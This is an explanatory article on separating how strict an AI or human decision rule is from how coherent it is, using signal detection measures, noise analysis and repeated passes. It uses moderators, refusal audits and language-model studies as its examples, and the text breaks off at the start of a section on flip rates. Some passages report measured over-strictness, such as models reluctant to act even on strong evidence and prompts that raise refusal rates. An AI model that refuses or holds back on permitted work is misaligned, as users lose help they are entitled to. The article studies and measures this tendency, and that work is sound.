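# Measuring how strict an AI decision rule is separately from how coherent it is

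## Strictness and coherence as two properties of a decision rule

AI systems make many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to take down a post, refuse a request or go ahead with an action. Each system follows a written or learned rule, and an auditor can measure two properties of that rule separately. Strictness is how readily the system imposes the restrictive response, such as removing or refusing. Coherence is how closely its decisions fit a single ordering of cases by seriousness, with a single cut-off. The methods for separating the two predate these systems. Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to study how people pick out faint sounds or half-remembered words, statisticians have built measures of agreement between raters, and legal scholars have studied judges who give different sentences for the same crime. The same arithmetic works for any decision-maker, human or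 AI.

Suppose three moderators, A, B and C, each check the same 1,000 posts against one rule. Of these posts, 200 break the rule and 800 do not.

| Moderator | Removed, of the 200 that break the rule | Removed, of the 800 that do not | Total removed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 80 | 230 | 87% |
| B | 180 | 200 | 380 | 78% |
| C | 100 | 130 | 230 | 77% |

Judged by accuracy, B and C are nearly the same moderator. They have opposite faults. B catches almost everything that breaks the rule and pays for it with a quarter of the harmless posts. C misses half of the bad posts and still manages to remove 130 harmless ones. Asking B to ease off would probably help. Asking C to ease off would spare some harmless posts and let through even more of the bad ones, because C's main trouble is telling the two kinds of post apart. (Accuracy is an odd yardstick here anyway. A moderator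 who removed nothing at all would score 80% and beat them both.)

Counting removals misleads in a different way, because the total doesn't show how many removals were deserved. A and C each take down 230 posts, but 150 of A's removals were deserved, compared with 100 of C's.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports two language models with nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a software tool, although one model rarely called it and the other called it on most examples.

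### A scale, an error and a threshold

One simple model lies behind nearly all the methods for auditing deciders like these. Every case has some degree of seriousness, a position on a scale. The decider reads that position with some error, and gives the response if the reading passes a threshold. In symbols, with s for the seriousness of the case, e for the error and t for the threshold, the decider responds when

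s + e > t.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example in which the reading, the threshold and the decision are all visible. A psychologist scores a child on a behaviour checklist and diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder if the score is 10 or higher. The score is the reading and 10 is the threshold, which signal detection theory calls the criterion. Usually the reading is hidden. For example, an auditor normally sees a juror's verdict but not how guilty the defendant seemed to that juror.

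For a moderator, a lower threshold means a stricter rule, since milder posts are enough to trigger removal. The direction reverses when meeting the threshold leads to a favourable response. If a judge grants asylum to claims that are strong enough, a higher threshold is stricter, because a claim must be stronger to avoid denial.

The smaller the error, the more sharply the chance of removal changes around the threshold. Suppose seriousness runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The moderator will remove a post at 6 about 84% of the time, a post at 5 half the time, and a post at 4 about 16% of the time. If the standard deviation is 3, those figures become 63%, 50% and 37%. If it is very large, the chance of removal is close to 50% however serious the post is. A perfectly coherent moderator has no such error, so it always makes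 the same decision about the same post and never removes a post while keeping a more serious one.

The decisions are the same whether the moderator misreads the post or briefly shifts the threshold. A bad mood could make every post look worse or make the moderator less forgiving, and the decisions would not show which. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian judges who review refugee cases, puts the error in the threshold, which only rearranges the same inequality.

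To score decisions, an auditor needs reference labels, which can come from a written policy, a panel or a later outcome. Removing a post is a hit if the label marks the post as breaking the rule and a false alarm if it does not. A has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The rates are 90% and 25% for B, and 50% and about 16% for C. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and raising it lowers both. B could therefore be A with a lower threshold, but no change of threshold could turn A into C, which has fewer hits and more false alarms. Signal detection theory uses d' to measure how well the decisions separate the labelled groups and c to measure where the threshold lies.

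Stanislaw and Todorov point out that most everyday measures blend the two, including the hit rate by itself, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the proportion of correct answers. This can lead people to choose the wrong remedy. For example, factory quality-control inspectors tend to find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become more reluctant to call an item faulty, although tired eyes may seem the more obvious cause. Remedies for that reluctance would not improve eyesight.

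The threshold also depends on both the decider and its instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found that changing the instructions placed before a user's request mostly changed how willing a model was to refuse, and had much less effect on how well it distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. An audit that records a model's name but not its instructions therefore doesn't fully identify the decision rule whose strictness it measured.

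### Misplaced thresholds, random error and divergence

The single error term hides an important distinction. Some errors are fresh each time: show the moderator the same post tomorrow and the reading comes out differently. Others are permanent quirks. A moderator who can't stand swearing will read every foul-mouthed post as worse than the policy does, today and next year. Writing v for the stable quirk and keeping e for the fresh error, the decider responds when

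s + v + e > t.

Now there are three ways to get poor results, and each leaves its own kind of mistake.

A misplaced threshold produces only one kind of mistake. If the threshold is too low and nothing else is wrong, the moderator removes every post that breaks the rule, plus the harmless posts that come closest to breaking it. The moderator is too strict, but its decisions are fully coherent.

Random error produces mistakes in both directions. These mistakes are most common near the threshold and don't repeat reliably. This is incoherence in the proper sense: two identical posts can get different decisions, or a nasty post can stay up while a milder one is removed.

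Divergence also produces mistakes in both directions, but the same mistakes recur every time. The moderator orders cases consistently, but in a different order from the one behind the labels. A moderator who hates swearing removes friendly banter full of profanity and leaves up cruelty in polite language. A likely example comes from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which had the models gemma4 and qwen3.5 apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. On one post, gemma4 focused on hostility to Christian sentiment and chose the label for intolerance, while qwen3.5 focused on the crude language and chose the label for rudeness. Across their disagreements, the two models cited substantially different rules. This only suggests that they order cases differently, because the rule a model cites may not be what drove its decision.

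C's record fits either random error or divergence. C may be distracted and half guessing, or may be consistently applying a private rule that only partly overlaps with the official one. Either way, C removes 100 bad posts and 130 harmless ones, so we can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. The difference matters a good deal in practice, because averaging several of C's decisions on each post would help if the errors are random but would do very little if C is following a private rule.

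People who study human judgment make much the same division under different names. *Noise*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Sibony and Sunstein, distinguishes "level noise" (one judge is tougher than another on average), "occasion noise" (the same judge decides differently on different days) and "pattern noise" (two judges would rank the same ten offenders in different orders). Level noise corresponds to differences in threshold, occasion noise to random error and pattern noise to divergence. The book cites a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, and it argues that pattern noise is the largest of the three in many settings.

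An older experiment provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Norris reports that Partridge and Eldridge gave 50 American district judges identical cases in 1974 and found large disparities in the sentences. Only a minor part of the disparities came from some judges being stricter than others across the board. The experiment does not show how much of the rest came from stable disagreement between judges and how much from chance on the day.

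Sibony and Sunstein also call algorithms noise-free, because the same inputs should give the same outputs. That is true of a fixed formula, but generally not of a language model that draws its answers at random from a range of likely ones. A confident tone does not guarantee consistency either. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026), a study of moderation at Reddit, reports that a model's confidence in its final answer can stay between 0.95 and 0.99 even while its classifications reverse. Even an algorithm with no random error can diverge.

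Random error can look like strictness. When most posts lie below the threshold, as they do if only a fifth break the rule, errors push more harmless posts above it than they pull bad posts below it. Suppose seriousness follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 1. A moderator who never errs removes about 16% of posts. With the same threshold and a random error of standard deviation 1, the moderator removes about 24%. An auditor who saw only this increase might conclude that the moderator had become stricter, and try to correct the wrong problem.

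The model makes the strong assumption that cases can be ordered on a single scale. Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, gives an example where this fails. Judges who are least inclined to side with employees in ordinary discrimination suits may be the most sympathetic to claims of reverse discrimination. If the two kinds of suit are pooled, the judges' disagreements seem to follow no consistent order, though a common scale is plausible within each kind. A platform policy that covers spam, threats and nudity can raise the same problem. It is therefore sensible to audit one rule at a time where there are enough cases, and to treat a single strictness score for a whole policy with some suspicion.

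### Coherent and wrong, or coherent and out of step

A more coherent court does not necessarily make better decisions, as an example from Fischman shows. Two judges decide every case wrongly in exactly the same way, so they never disagree. A third judge then joins who decides every case correctly. Two of the three possible pairs of judges now disagree about every case, but if the judges share the work equally, the court's error rate falls from 100% to about 67%. The court could restore consistency by removing the third judge, but its error rate would return to 100%.

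An automated word filter removes any post that contains a listed word, and it gives the same answer every time, regardless of pressure. If the list is a poor stand-in for the policy, the filter is perfectly coherent but applies the wrong ordering. Coherence therefore doesn't show that the content of a rule is right. It still has some value of its own, as Fischman notes, because people can predict how a consistent court will treat them and like cases get like treatment.

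Conversely, a decider that often disagrees with the reference labels may be perfectly coherent, and may even be right. One source of disagreement is divergence. A steady decider that orders cases differently from the labels will keep disagreeing with them throughout the audit. Another source is error in the labels. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 posts, a flawless moderator removes exactly the 200 that break the rule, but the labels come from an annotator who gets 10% of the posts of each kind wrong. The annotator marks 180 of the rule-breaking posts and 80 of the harmless ones as bad, 260 in all. The moderator removes only 180 of those 260, for a hit rate of 69%, which is lower than the 75% that A scored against correct labels.

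On Reddit, much of the model's apparent error seems to have come from the human labels it was scored against. O'Herlihy and Català examined more than 193,000 decisions by a moderation model and had a second model check whether each decision could be derived from the written rules. In about 80% of the cases where human moderators had removed something and the model had approved it, the rules supported the approval. Sometimes the humans were enforcing unwritten norms, and sometimes the rules allowed either answer. Scoring by agreement counted all of these approvals as the model's mistakes. The 80% is probably somewhat high, since it relies on the second model's reading of the rules and counts as defensible any decision that an ambiguous rule could reasonably support. Even if the figure were much lower, disagreement with moderators would be a poor measure of incoherence. In about 6% of cases,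 the model and the human agreed on a decision that the rules did not support, which scoring by agreement counts as correct.

Sometimes no better set of labels exists. When people compared the conflicting decisions of the two models in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, their agreement on which decision was better reached only 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) proposes splitting the test questions into two groups. Where annotators largely agree, the model's answers are scored right or wrong. Where they don't, its answers are compared with the full distribution of human answers. This seems a reasonable minimum for any audit that faults a decider for departing from human judgments on questions where people disagree.

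### What different kinds of data can identify

The most common data, how often a decider says yes, are also the least informative. Platforms, courts and AI companies can all collect them, but can learn almost nothing from them about how the decider chose. A fourth moderator who used a random device that came up "remove" 23% of the time would remove about 230 posts, just like A and C, without reading any of them. About 46 of those posts would break the rule, by chance. Norris likewise observes that approval rates alone cannot distinguish a judge who approved exactly the claimants who met the legal standard from one who approved as many by tossing coins.

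A response rate cannot determine both the threshold and the spread of the error, however large the sample, because it is one number and the model has at least two unknowns. For any spread of error, some threshold gives the same removal rate. For example, if the seriousness of posts follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a moderator with no error and a threshold of 0.74 removes 23% of posts. So does a moderator whose error has a standard deviation of 1 and whose threshold is 1.04, or one whose error has a standard deviation of 3 and whose threshold is 2.34.

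Comparing two deciders with equal rates doesn't help either. Fischman imagines two judges who each find for the plaintiff in half of an identical set of cases. They could agree on every case, on none, or, if both are flipping coins, on about half. Unequal rates are slightly more informative. B removes 380 posts and A removes 230 from the same pile, so they must disagree about at least 150 posts, no matter how well either of them reads.

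Every further kind of data settles some of these questions and leaves others open.

| Data the auditor has | What they can identify | What they cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| Response rates alone | How often each decider responds; a minimum amount of disagreement, if the deciders faced the same or randomly assigned cases | Whether a rate reflects the threshold or the error; whether any decision was right |
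| One decision on each labelled case | The threshold relative to the labels; how well decisions separate the labelled groups | Whether poor separation comes from random error, divergence or bad labels |
| The same cases shown again | Random error, through the share of answers that change | Whether the threshold is in the right place; whether a steady ordering is the right one |
| Several deciders on the same cases | Who is stricter than whom; how far their decisions fit a common ordering | Which decider is right; without repeats, how much disagreement is stable |
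| One decision per case, with a later check on some | Among deciders with equal response rates, whose choices hold up better | Mistakes in cases that never reach the check; whether the checker applies the right standard |

These gaps suggest combining labels with repeated decisions. Labels show that C separates the posts badly, but not why. Showing C the same posts a second time would help narrow down the cause. If C removes the same 230 posts again, random error is an unlikely explanation, and the auditor should look for a private rule or faults in the labels. If many of the answers change, at least part of the problem is error that varies between runs. Repeats without labels would not reveal the word filter's faults, because it would give the same answers each time.

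When A, B and C decide the same posts, an auditor can compare which posts each one removes, which separate totals don't show. If B also removes nearly all the posts that A removes, the two probably share an ordering and differ in strictness. If B removes far more posts overall but leaves up many that A removes, strictness can't fully explain the difference. This comparison doesn't require labels, but an auditor would need them to know whether a shared ordering is a good one.

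The last row of the table describes many courts and any platform with an appeals process, where each case gets one decision and someone else later reviews some of the cases. Suppose an appeals desk reviews every removal and never makes a mistake. It would uphold 150 of A's 230 removals (65%) and 100 of C's 230 (43%). These reviews distinguish two moderators with identical removal rates, without anyone having to label all the original posts. The comparison is fair only if posts were assigned to moderators at random, since a moderator who gets easier cases will look better on appeal. The desk also reviews only removals, so it misses the 50 rule-breaking posts that A left up and the 100 that C left up.

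## Measuring the threshold against labelled cases

An auditor with one decision on each labelled case can calculate d' and c from two rates in any spreadsheet. The formulas come from signal detection theory, which psychologists took up widely after a 1966 book by Green and Swets.

### From counts to d' and c

The auditor first chooses which response counts as positive. The restrictive response (removing, refusing or holding back) is the simplest choice, because a lower c then always means a stricter decider. For the three moderators, the positive response is removal. H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate.

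Next the auditor turns each rate into a z score. The z score of a rate p is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

| Moderator | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.67 | −1.28 | 1.96 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 1.96 | −0.30 |
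| C | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.98 | 0.98 | +0.49 |

The formulas follow from a model with two bell curves, one for a moderator's readings of harmless posts and one for its readings of rule-breaking posts. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The harmless curve is centred on 0, the other is centred on d', and the threshold is at t. The false-alarm rate is the part of the harmless curve above t, so z(F) = −t. The hit rate is the part of the other curve above t, so z(H) = d' − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d'. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives t − d'/2, the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the curves.

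A's threshold is at 1.28 and the midpoint is at 0.98, so A's line is 0.30 standard deviations above the midpoint and A leans towards leaving posts up. B's line is equally far below it. Their d' values are identical, which confirms that B could be A with a lower threshold, and the gap of 0.61 in c says how far B would have to move to match A. C has half the discrimination of either. (A c of zero isn't a target. The best place for the threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs.)

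### Rates of zero and one

The formulas fail when a moderator removes every rule-breaking post or no harmless ones, because the z score of 1 or 0 is infinite. The usual correction, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each kind, before dividing. Its advocates apply it even when neither rate is extreme. For A, it gives a hit rate of 150.5/201 and a false-alarm rate of 80.5/801, which lowers d' from 1.96 to 1.95, so the correction hardly matters in a test of this size.

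The correction matters more in small tests. Suppose a moderator removes every rule-breaking post it sees. Its corrected hit rate has a z score of 2.81 if there were 200 such posts, but only 1.98 if there were 20. The smaller test lowers d' by about 0.8 for the same perfect record, so auditors shouldn't compare near-perfect deciders across tests of different sizes.

Another rule changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases behind the rate. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared it with the log-linear rule by simulating thousands of experiments with a known d'. With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56. With a true d' of 3 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it gave 3.12, while the log-linear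 rule gave 2.98. The log-linear rule was usually closer to the true value, and its errors were always underestimates.

Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, still prefer the 1/(2N) rule because it leaves most data unchanged. They also repeat an earlier objection that Hautus simulated unrealistically low thresholds. That objection may be fair for human volunteers, but language models often give one answer to nearly everything. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six openly available models, before and after they were trained as assistants, whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. In 24 of 72 comparisons between two versions of a prompt, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text under both. The log-linear rule therefore looks like the safer default for AI systems.

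### How many cases an audit needs

Both measures are estimates, and another sample of posts would give slightly different values. The standard large-sample formula for the variance of d', which goes back to Gourevitch and Galanter (1967), in *A significance test for one parameter isosensitivity functions*, adds one term for each rate:

variance of d' ≈ H(1 − H) / (N₁ × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (N₀ × φ(z(F))²)

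Here N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of positive and negative cases, and φ is the height of the bell curve at the given z score. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Because d' is the difference between the two z scores and c is minus half their sum, the standard error of c is half that of d'. The standard errors of d' and c are 0.11 and 0.06 for A, 0.13 and 0.07 for B, and 0.10 and 0.05 for C. The gap in c between A and B is about seven times its standard error, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

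The formula sometimes greatly overstates the variance when there are few cases, as Suero and colleagues found in simulated experiments with 20 to 80 cases of each kind. They recommend a method by the psychologist Jeff Miller, which lists every number of hits that could have occurred, works out the z score and probability of each, and calculates the variance directly from that list.

The formula also gives the sample size an audit needs. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a new version of A's instructions has lowered c from 0.30 to 0.10. With separate samples for the two versions, each sample needs about 460 rule-breaking posts and 460 harmless ones. If only a fifth of the posts break the rule, as in the pile that A, B and C checked, each sample needs about 1,300 posts in total. Comparing a single version with a fixed target takes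 one sample of about half that size. Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many posts.

Measuring discrimination takes more posts than measuring the threshold. The standard error of d' is twice that of c, so detecting a change of 0.2 in d' takes about four times as many posts as detecting the same change in c, or nearly 1,900 of each kind in each sample. An audit of ordinary size can therefore show that a threshold has moved without showing whether discrimination has also changed.

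These numbers are valid only if every case is an independent draw, and posts from the same thread or user are not independent. Laubrock's test set had a similar problem, because several AI texts could derive from one human original, so he used a bootstrap that repeatedly redraws whole families of related texts at random and recalculates the measures. Running both versions of a system on the same posts usually helps too, because an unusually hard post is then hard for both. The auditor should redraw the same posts for both versions when calculating the error of the difference.

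### Whether two settings lie on one curve

Varying a moderator's threshold while keeping everything else fixed changes its hit rate and false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the moderator removes nothing, to the top right, where it is so low that the moderator removes everything. A and B lie on the same curve. At C's false-alarm rate of 16%, that curve has a hit rate of about 83%, but C's hit rate is only 50%.

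The area under the curve measures discrimination independently of the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen rule-breaking post gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an area of 1 is perfect discrimination. Assuming equal bell curves, as before, the area is 0.92 for A and B and 0.76 for C.

An auditor can use this to check whether a change to a system has moved only its threshold. If it has, the old and new settings lie on the same curve and have the same d'. Gourevitch and Galanter's test divides the difference between the two d' values by its standard error. Suppose A gets an added instruction to remove posts when in doubt, and on a fresh set of 200 rule-breaking and 800 harmless posts it removes 168 and 180. Its c has fallen from 0.30 to −0.12, a shift of about five standard errors, while its d' has fallen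 from 1.96 to 1.75, a shift of only 1.3 standard errors. The new instruction has clearly made A stricter. Whether it has also made A worse at telling posts apart is unclear, because the 95% interval for the change in d' runs from a loss of 0.53 to a gain of 0.11. Reporting "no significant change in discrimination" without that interval would be falsely reassuring.

Some changes seem to act almost entirely on the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov describe research on juries in which the wording of the instructions about reasonable doubt affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. Laubrock found much the same in language models. Some of his prompts stated what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average, and whenever c moved, it moved towards answering "AI". The same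 change moved d' by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. c shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the models' answers left clear room for movement, while d' shifted reliably in three of them.

Swapping the order of the two possible answers in the question moved c by 0.78 on average, more than the difference between A and B. An audit of a language model should therefore use several answer orders and wordings, or its measure of strictness may largely reflect the question's wording.

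### Unequal spreads and the case of temperature

So far we have assumed that both bell curves have the same standard deviation, which is often false. For example, if rule-breaking posts range from mild insults to death threats while harmless posts are all rather alike, the readings of rule-breaking posts will spread more widely.

When the spreads differ, moving the threshold changes d' even though the curves don't change. Suppose harmless posts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and rule-breaking posts have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.25. The formula gives a d' of 1.7 with the threshold at 0.5, 1.9 at 1.5, and 2.1 at 2.5. An auditor would wrongly conclude that a more lenient moderator was better at telling rule-breaking posts from harmless ones.

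Graded responses can reveal this problem, but a single pair of rates can't. If a moderator rates each post from 1 to 6, the auditor can treat "2 or above" as a removal and calculate H and F, then do the same for "3 or above", and so on, which gives five points on the ROC curve. This is easy with the many AI systems that produce a probability or a score. The auditor then plots z(H) against z(F) to get the z-ROC, which is a straight line if both groups of readings follow bell curves. Its slope is the standard deviation of the negative group divided by that of the positive group, so a slope of 1 means equal spreads. In the example above, the slope is 0.8.

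Stanislaw and Todorov work through a case with 50 positive and 25 negative trials and a six-point scale. Depending on which of the five cut-offs they use, the same person has a d' anywhere from 0.84 to 1.86. The slope is 1.28, so here the negative trials vary more. They recommend that researchers get evidence of equal spreads before relying on d' at all. Where the spreads differ, an auditor can use the area under the fitted curve, or a version of d' that allows for the slope s:

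d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

For the moderator with the slope of 0.8, this gives 1.77 at every threshold. An older substitute called A', which people sometimes use because it doesn't assume bell curves, varied with the threshold in Stanislaw and Todorov's example. They note that Macmillan and Creelman, who wrote a standard guide to the theory, have argued against using it.

Unequal spreads also occur in language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, works like a threshold. If it did, changing it would move c but not the area under the ROC curve. Cacioli gave 8,000 trivia questions to three models with seven or eight billion parameters and ran every question at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. The positive cases were the answers that the model got right, and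 the reading was the average log-probability the model had given to the words of its answer.

Raising the temperature from its lowest to its highest setting increased the area by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the model and question set, and also increased c. The slope of the z-ROC was below 1 in all 42 conditions, mostly between about 0.5 and 0.85. The readings of correct answers were therefore always more widely spread, and an equal-variance d' would have been misleading in every condition.

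Accuracy fell as the temperature rose, so the increase in the area doesn't mean that the models had more knowledge at higher temperatures. On one of the question sets, the version of Llama 3 without assistant training went from 59% correct to 34%. Raising the temperature changed which answers the model gave, and so changed which trials counted as positive. It also spread out the log-probabilities. Neither effect would occur in quite this way in a moderation audit, where the label belongs to the post and doesn't depend on what the model does. By contrast, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) found that in three of four models, temperature changed accuracy without changing how well the model's confidence tracked whether it was right.

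Temperature is a poor control for strictness in moderation as well. When a model draws its answer at random from "remove" and "keep", a high enough temperature pushes the chance of removal towards 50% for every post, however serious. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate therefore both move towards 50%, and d' and c both move towards zero. Raising the temperature makes a lenient model look stricter and a strict one look more lenient, when it has only made their answers more random.

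Cacioli also tried telling the models to be cautious. The two assistant models declined to answer about a tenth of the questions, but c barely moved and discrimination got slightly worse. Laubrock and Gupta and Tanwisuth found that prompts acted mainly on the threshold, but they measured different judgments, so Cacioli's result doesn't overturn theirs. Still, an auditor can't assume that an instruction will change only the threshold, and has to measure d' before and after each change.

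### Cases graded by seriousness

Labels that say only "breaks the rule" or "harmless" throw away a good deal. If a panel or a written scheme can place each case on a scale of seriousness, the auditor can measure the threshold on that scale directly, by fitting a logistic curve to the decisions:

chance of removal = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(s − τ)))

Here s is the seriousness of the post. The threshold τ is the seriousness at which the moderator removes half of the posts. The slope a measures discrimination, which is how sharply removals increase around τ. If the only error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a is roughly 1.7/σ.

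Two moderators with the same threshold might have records like these:

| Seriousness of the post (0 to 10) | Removed, steep curve (a = 1.2, τ = 5.5) | Removed, shallow curve (a = 0.5, τ = 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 22% |
| 4 | 14% | 32% |
| 5 | 35% | 44% |
| 6 | 65% | 56% |
| 7 | 86% | 68% |
| 8 | 95% | 78% |

If the policy is to remove everything above 5, both moderators are lenient by half a point. The one with the shallow curve also removes more than a fifth of the mild posts at 3 and keeps more than a fifth of the serious ones at 8, and no change to its threshold would correct both errors.

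The grades have to come from a source other than the moderator being audited, and they need to cover enough posts near the crossing point, since posts that everyone removes or everyone keeps give little information about where the line is. Plotting the raw percentages next to the fitted curve also helps. Dong and colleagues, who used this method to study when language models decide to act, found that 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined thresholds did not answer yes to even half the cases at any level of evidence. For those models, the crossing point is an extrapolation. Such a model might have a high threshold, or it might have a general reluctance that more serious cases don't overcome, and the fitted τ alone can't distinguish the two.

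The crossing point corresponds to c divided by d', not to c alone. Suppose the average rule-breaking post is D points more serious than the average harmless one, and the moderator's readings have a standard deviation of σ. Then d' is D/σ, and c is the distance from the midpoint to the threshold, also divided by σ. Dividing c by d' cancels σ and leaves that distance as a fraction of D, which is a position on the seriousness scale. In practice, Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between τ and c/d' across their models.

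### How c and d' can mislead

The sign of c depends on which response the auditor counts as positive, and the value of c alone doesn't show which one that was. If the auditor counts "keep" as the positive response for A, its hit rate becomes the 90% of harmless posts it keeps, and its false-alarm rate becomes the 25% of rule-breaking posts it keeps. Those are B's two rates under the original coding. A's d' is still 1.96, but its c is now −0.30, so a careless reader would think A was the strict one. Some authors also leave out the minus sign in the formula, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out. In work on AI agents, where the positive response is often acting, a positive c means that the agent holds back, which is the restrictive choice. An audit report should therefore say in words which way its deciders lean.

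A bias towards a particular word can also look like strictness. A model that tends to answer "No" will seem lenient when the question is "Should this post come down?" and strict when the question is "Is this post acceptable?". Asking both questions and comparing the answers reveals the bias.

Deciders with different discrimination are hard to rank by threshold, because c and c/d' can rank them differently. A hypothetical newcomer that removes 119 of the 200 rule-breaking posts and 184 of the 800 harmless ones has a d' of 0.98 and a c of 0.25. By c, the newcomer is slightly stricter than A, whose c is 0.30. By c/d', it is more lenient, at 0.25 against A's 0.16. Both are true because the newcomer's line is at a more serious point on the scale, but its readings are so scattered that many mild posts cross the line anyway. The better guide to where a decider draws its line is c/d', while c is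 better for judging how its two error rates are balanced. The problem mostly goes away when two deciders have similar values of d'.

An older index, β, is worse because it mixes the threshold with discrimination by design. It is the height of the positive curve at the threshold divided by the height of the negative curve there, and its logarithm equals c × d'. A has a β of 1.81 and C has 1.62, which makes A look more lenient than C, although C is more lenient by both c and c/d'. Waldmann and Göttert argue that β is fine as a likelihood ratio, but that anyone who wants to use it as a measure of strictness has to change the formula.

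The choice of test cases can change c even when the decider stays the same. The share of posts that break the rule has no direct effect, since the auditor calculates each rate within its own group, but it can have an indirect one if the decider knows or guesses the share and adjusts to it, as Laubrock's models did when told. The difficulty of the posts in each group does affect c. Suppose an auditor replaces the harmless posts in A's test with borderline ones that A reads, on average, one standard deviation higher. A keeps the same threshold and still catches 75% of the rule-breaking posts, but its false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 39% and its c falls from +0.30 to −0.20. A now looks strict instead of lenient because c measures distance from a midpoint, and the midpoint has moved. The same c on two benchmarks may therefore describe quite different thresholds. Comparisons are safe between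 deciders that faced the same cases, or on a scale of seriousness that the benchmarks share.

Wrong labels distort both measures. The flawless moderator from the earlier example has a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 3% when scored against the annotator's faulty labels. That gives a d' of 2.43, when the true value is infinite, and a c of +0.71, which makes a perfect moderator look more lenient than A or C. Most of the labelling errors are harmless posts marked as bad, because there are more harmless posts to mislabel, and the moderator's correct decisions to leave those posts up are counted as misses.

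Finally, random error and divergence lower d' in the same way. Suppose the two groups of posts are 2 points apart in average seriousness, with no spread within each group. A moderator's stable quirks have a variance of 3 and its fresh errors a variance of 1. The total variance is 4, so the standard deviation is 2 and d' is 1. A second moderator with the two variances swapped would also have a d' of 1. If they saw the posts again, the first moderator would give mostly the same answers, but the second would change many of them.

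A d' clearly below zero is an exception. Random error can only pull d' down to zero, so once chance in a small sample and a mix-up of the answers are ruled out, a negative d' means that the decider orders the cases backwards. Several of Laubrock's models did this. On short chat messages, an assistant-trained model called Gemma 3 12B had a d' of −0.81, so it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, so the models did contain the information needed to tell them apart. But most of the assistant-trained models took long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, and in this collection those were more typical of the human messages. Changing such a model's threshold would change how often it said "AI" but would not correct the order in which it ranked the texts.

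## Measuring coherence by asking about the same case again

An auditor can't tell from a low d' alone whether a moderator misreads posts at random or consistently ranks them by its own standard. Psychologists who study hearing had the same problem with listeners who missed faint tones, and they solved it by playing the same recordings twice. An auditor can similarly show the moderator the same cases on two separate passes and compare the answers to estimate its random error, without any reference labels.

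### The double-pass method

On the second pass the case hasn't changed and neither have the decider's stable quirks, so only fresh error can change the answer. In the earlier notation, the first reading is s + v + e₁ and the second is s + v + e₂. The correlation between the two readings, r, is the share of their variance that repeats:

r = var(s + v) / (var(s + v) + var(e))

A repeat correlation of 1 means no random error, and 0 means nothing but random error.

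Green, co-author of the 1966 book on signal detection, used this method to study hearing in 1964, and Burgess and Colborne applied it to vision in 1988. In a typical experiment, people give the same answer the second time on only about three trials in four, whereas answering by coin flip would give a match on half.

Vilidaite and Baker (2017), in *Individual differences in internal noise are consistent across two measurement techniques*, note that researchers have since extended the method to more cognitive tasks. The method needs no labels, as their own experiment shows. Seven people saw two striped patches in quick succession, with contrasts that varied at random, and chose the one that looked brighter. They did 100 trials in each condition and then repeated them with the same random contrasts. In some conditions neither patch contained the extra contrast that made one choice correct, so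 there was no accuracy to measure, but the experimenters could still count how often each person made the same choice twice.

The decider must not be able to look up its first answer. A language model therefore needs a fresh conversation for each repeat and no stored reply from the first pass.

### Why the flip rate misleads

The flip rate is the obvious summary of a double pass. It is the share of cases that get a different answer the second time, but it depends heavily on how often the decider responds at all.

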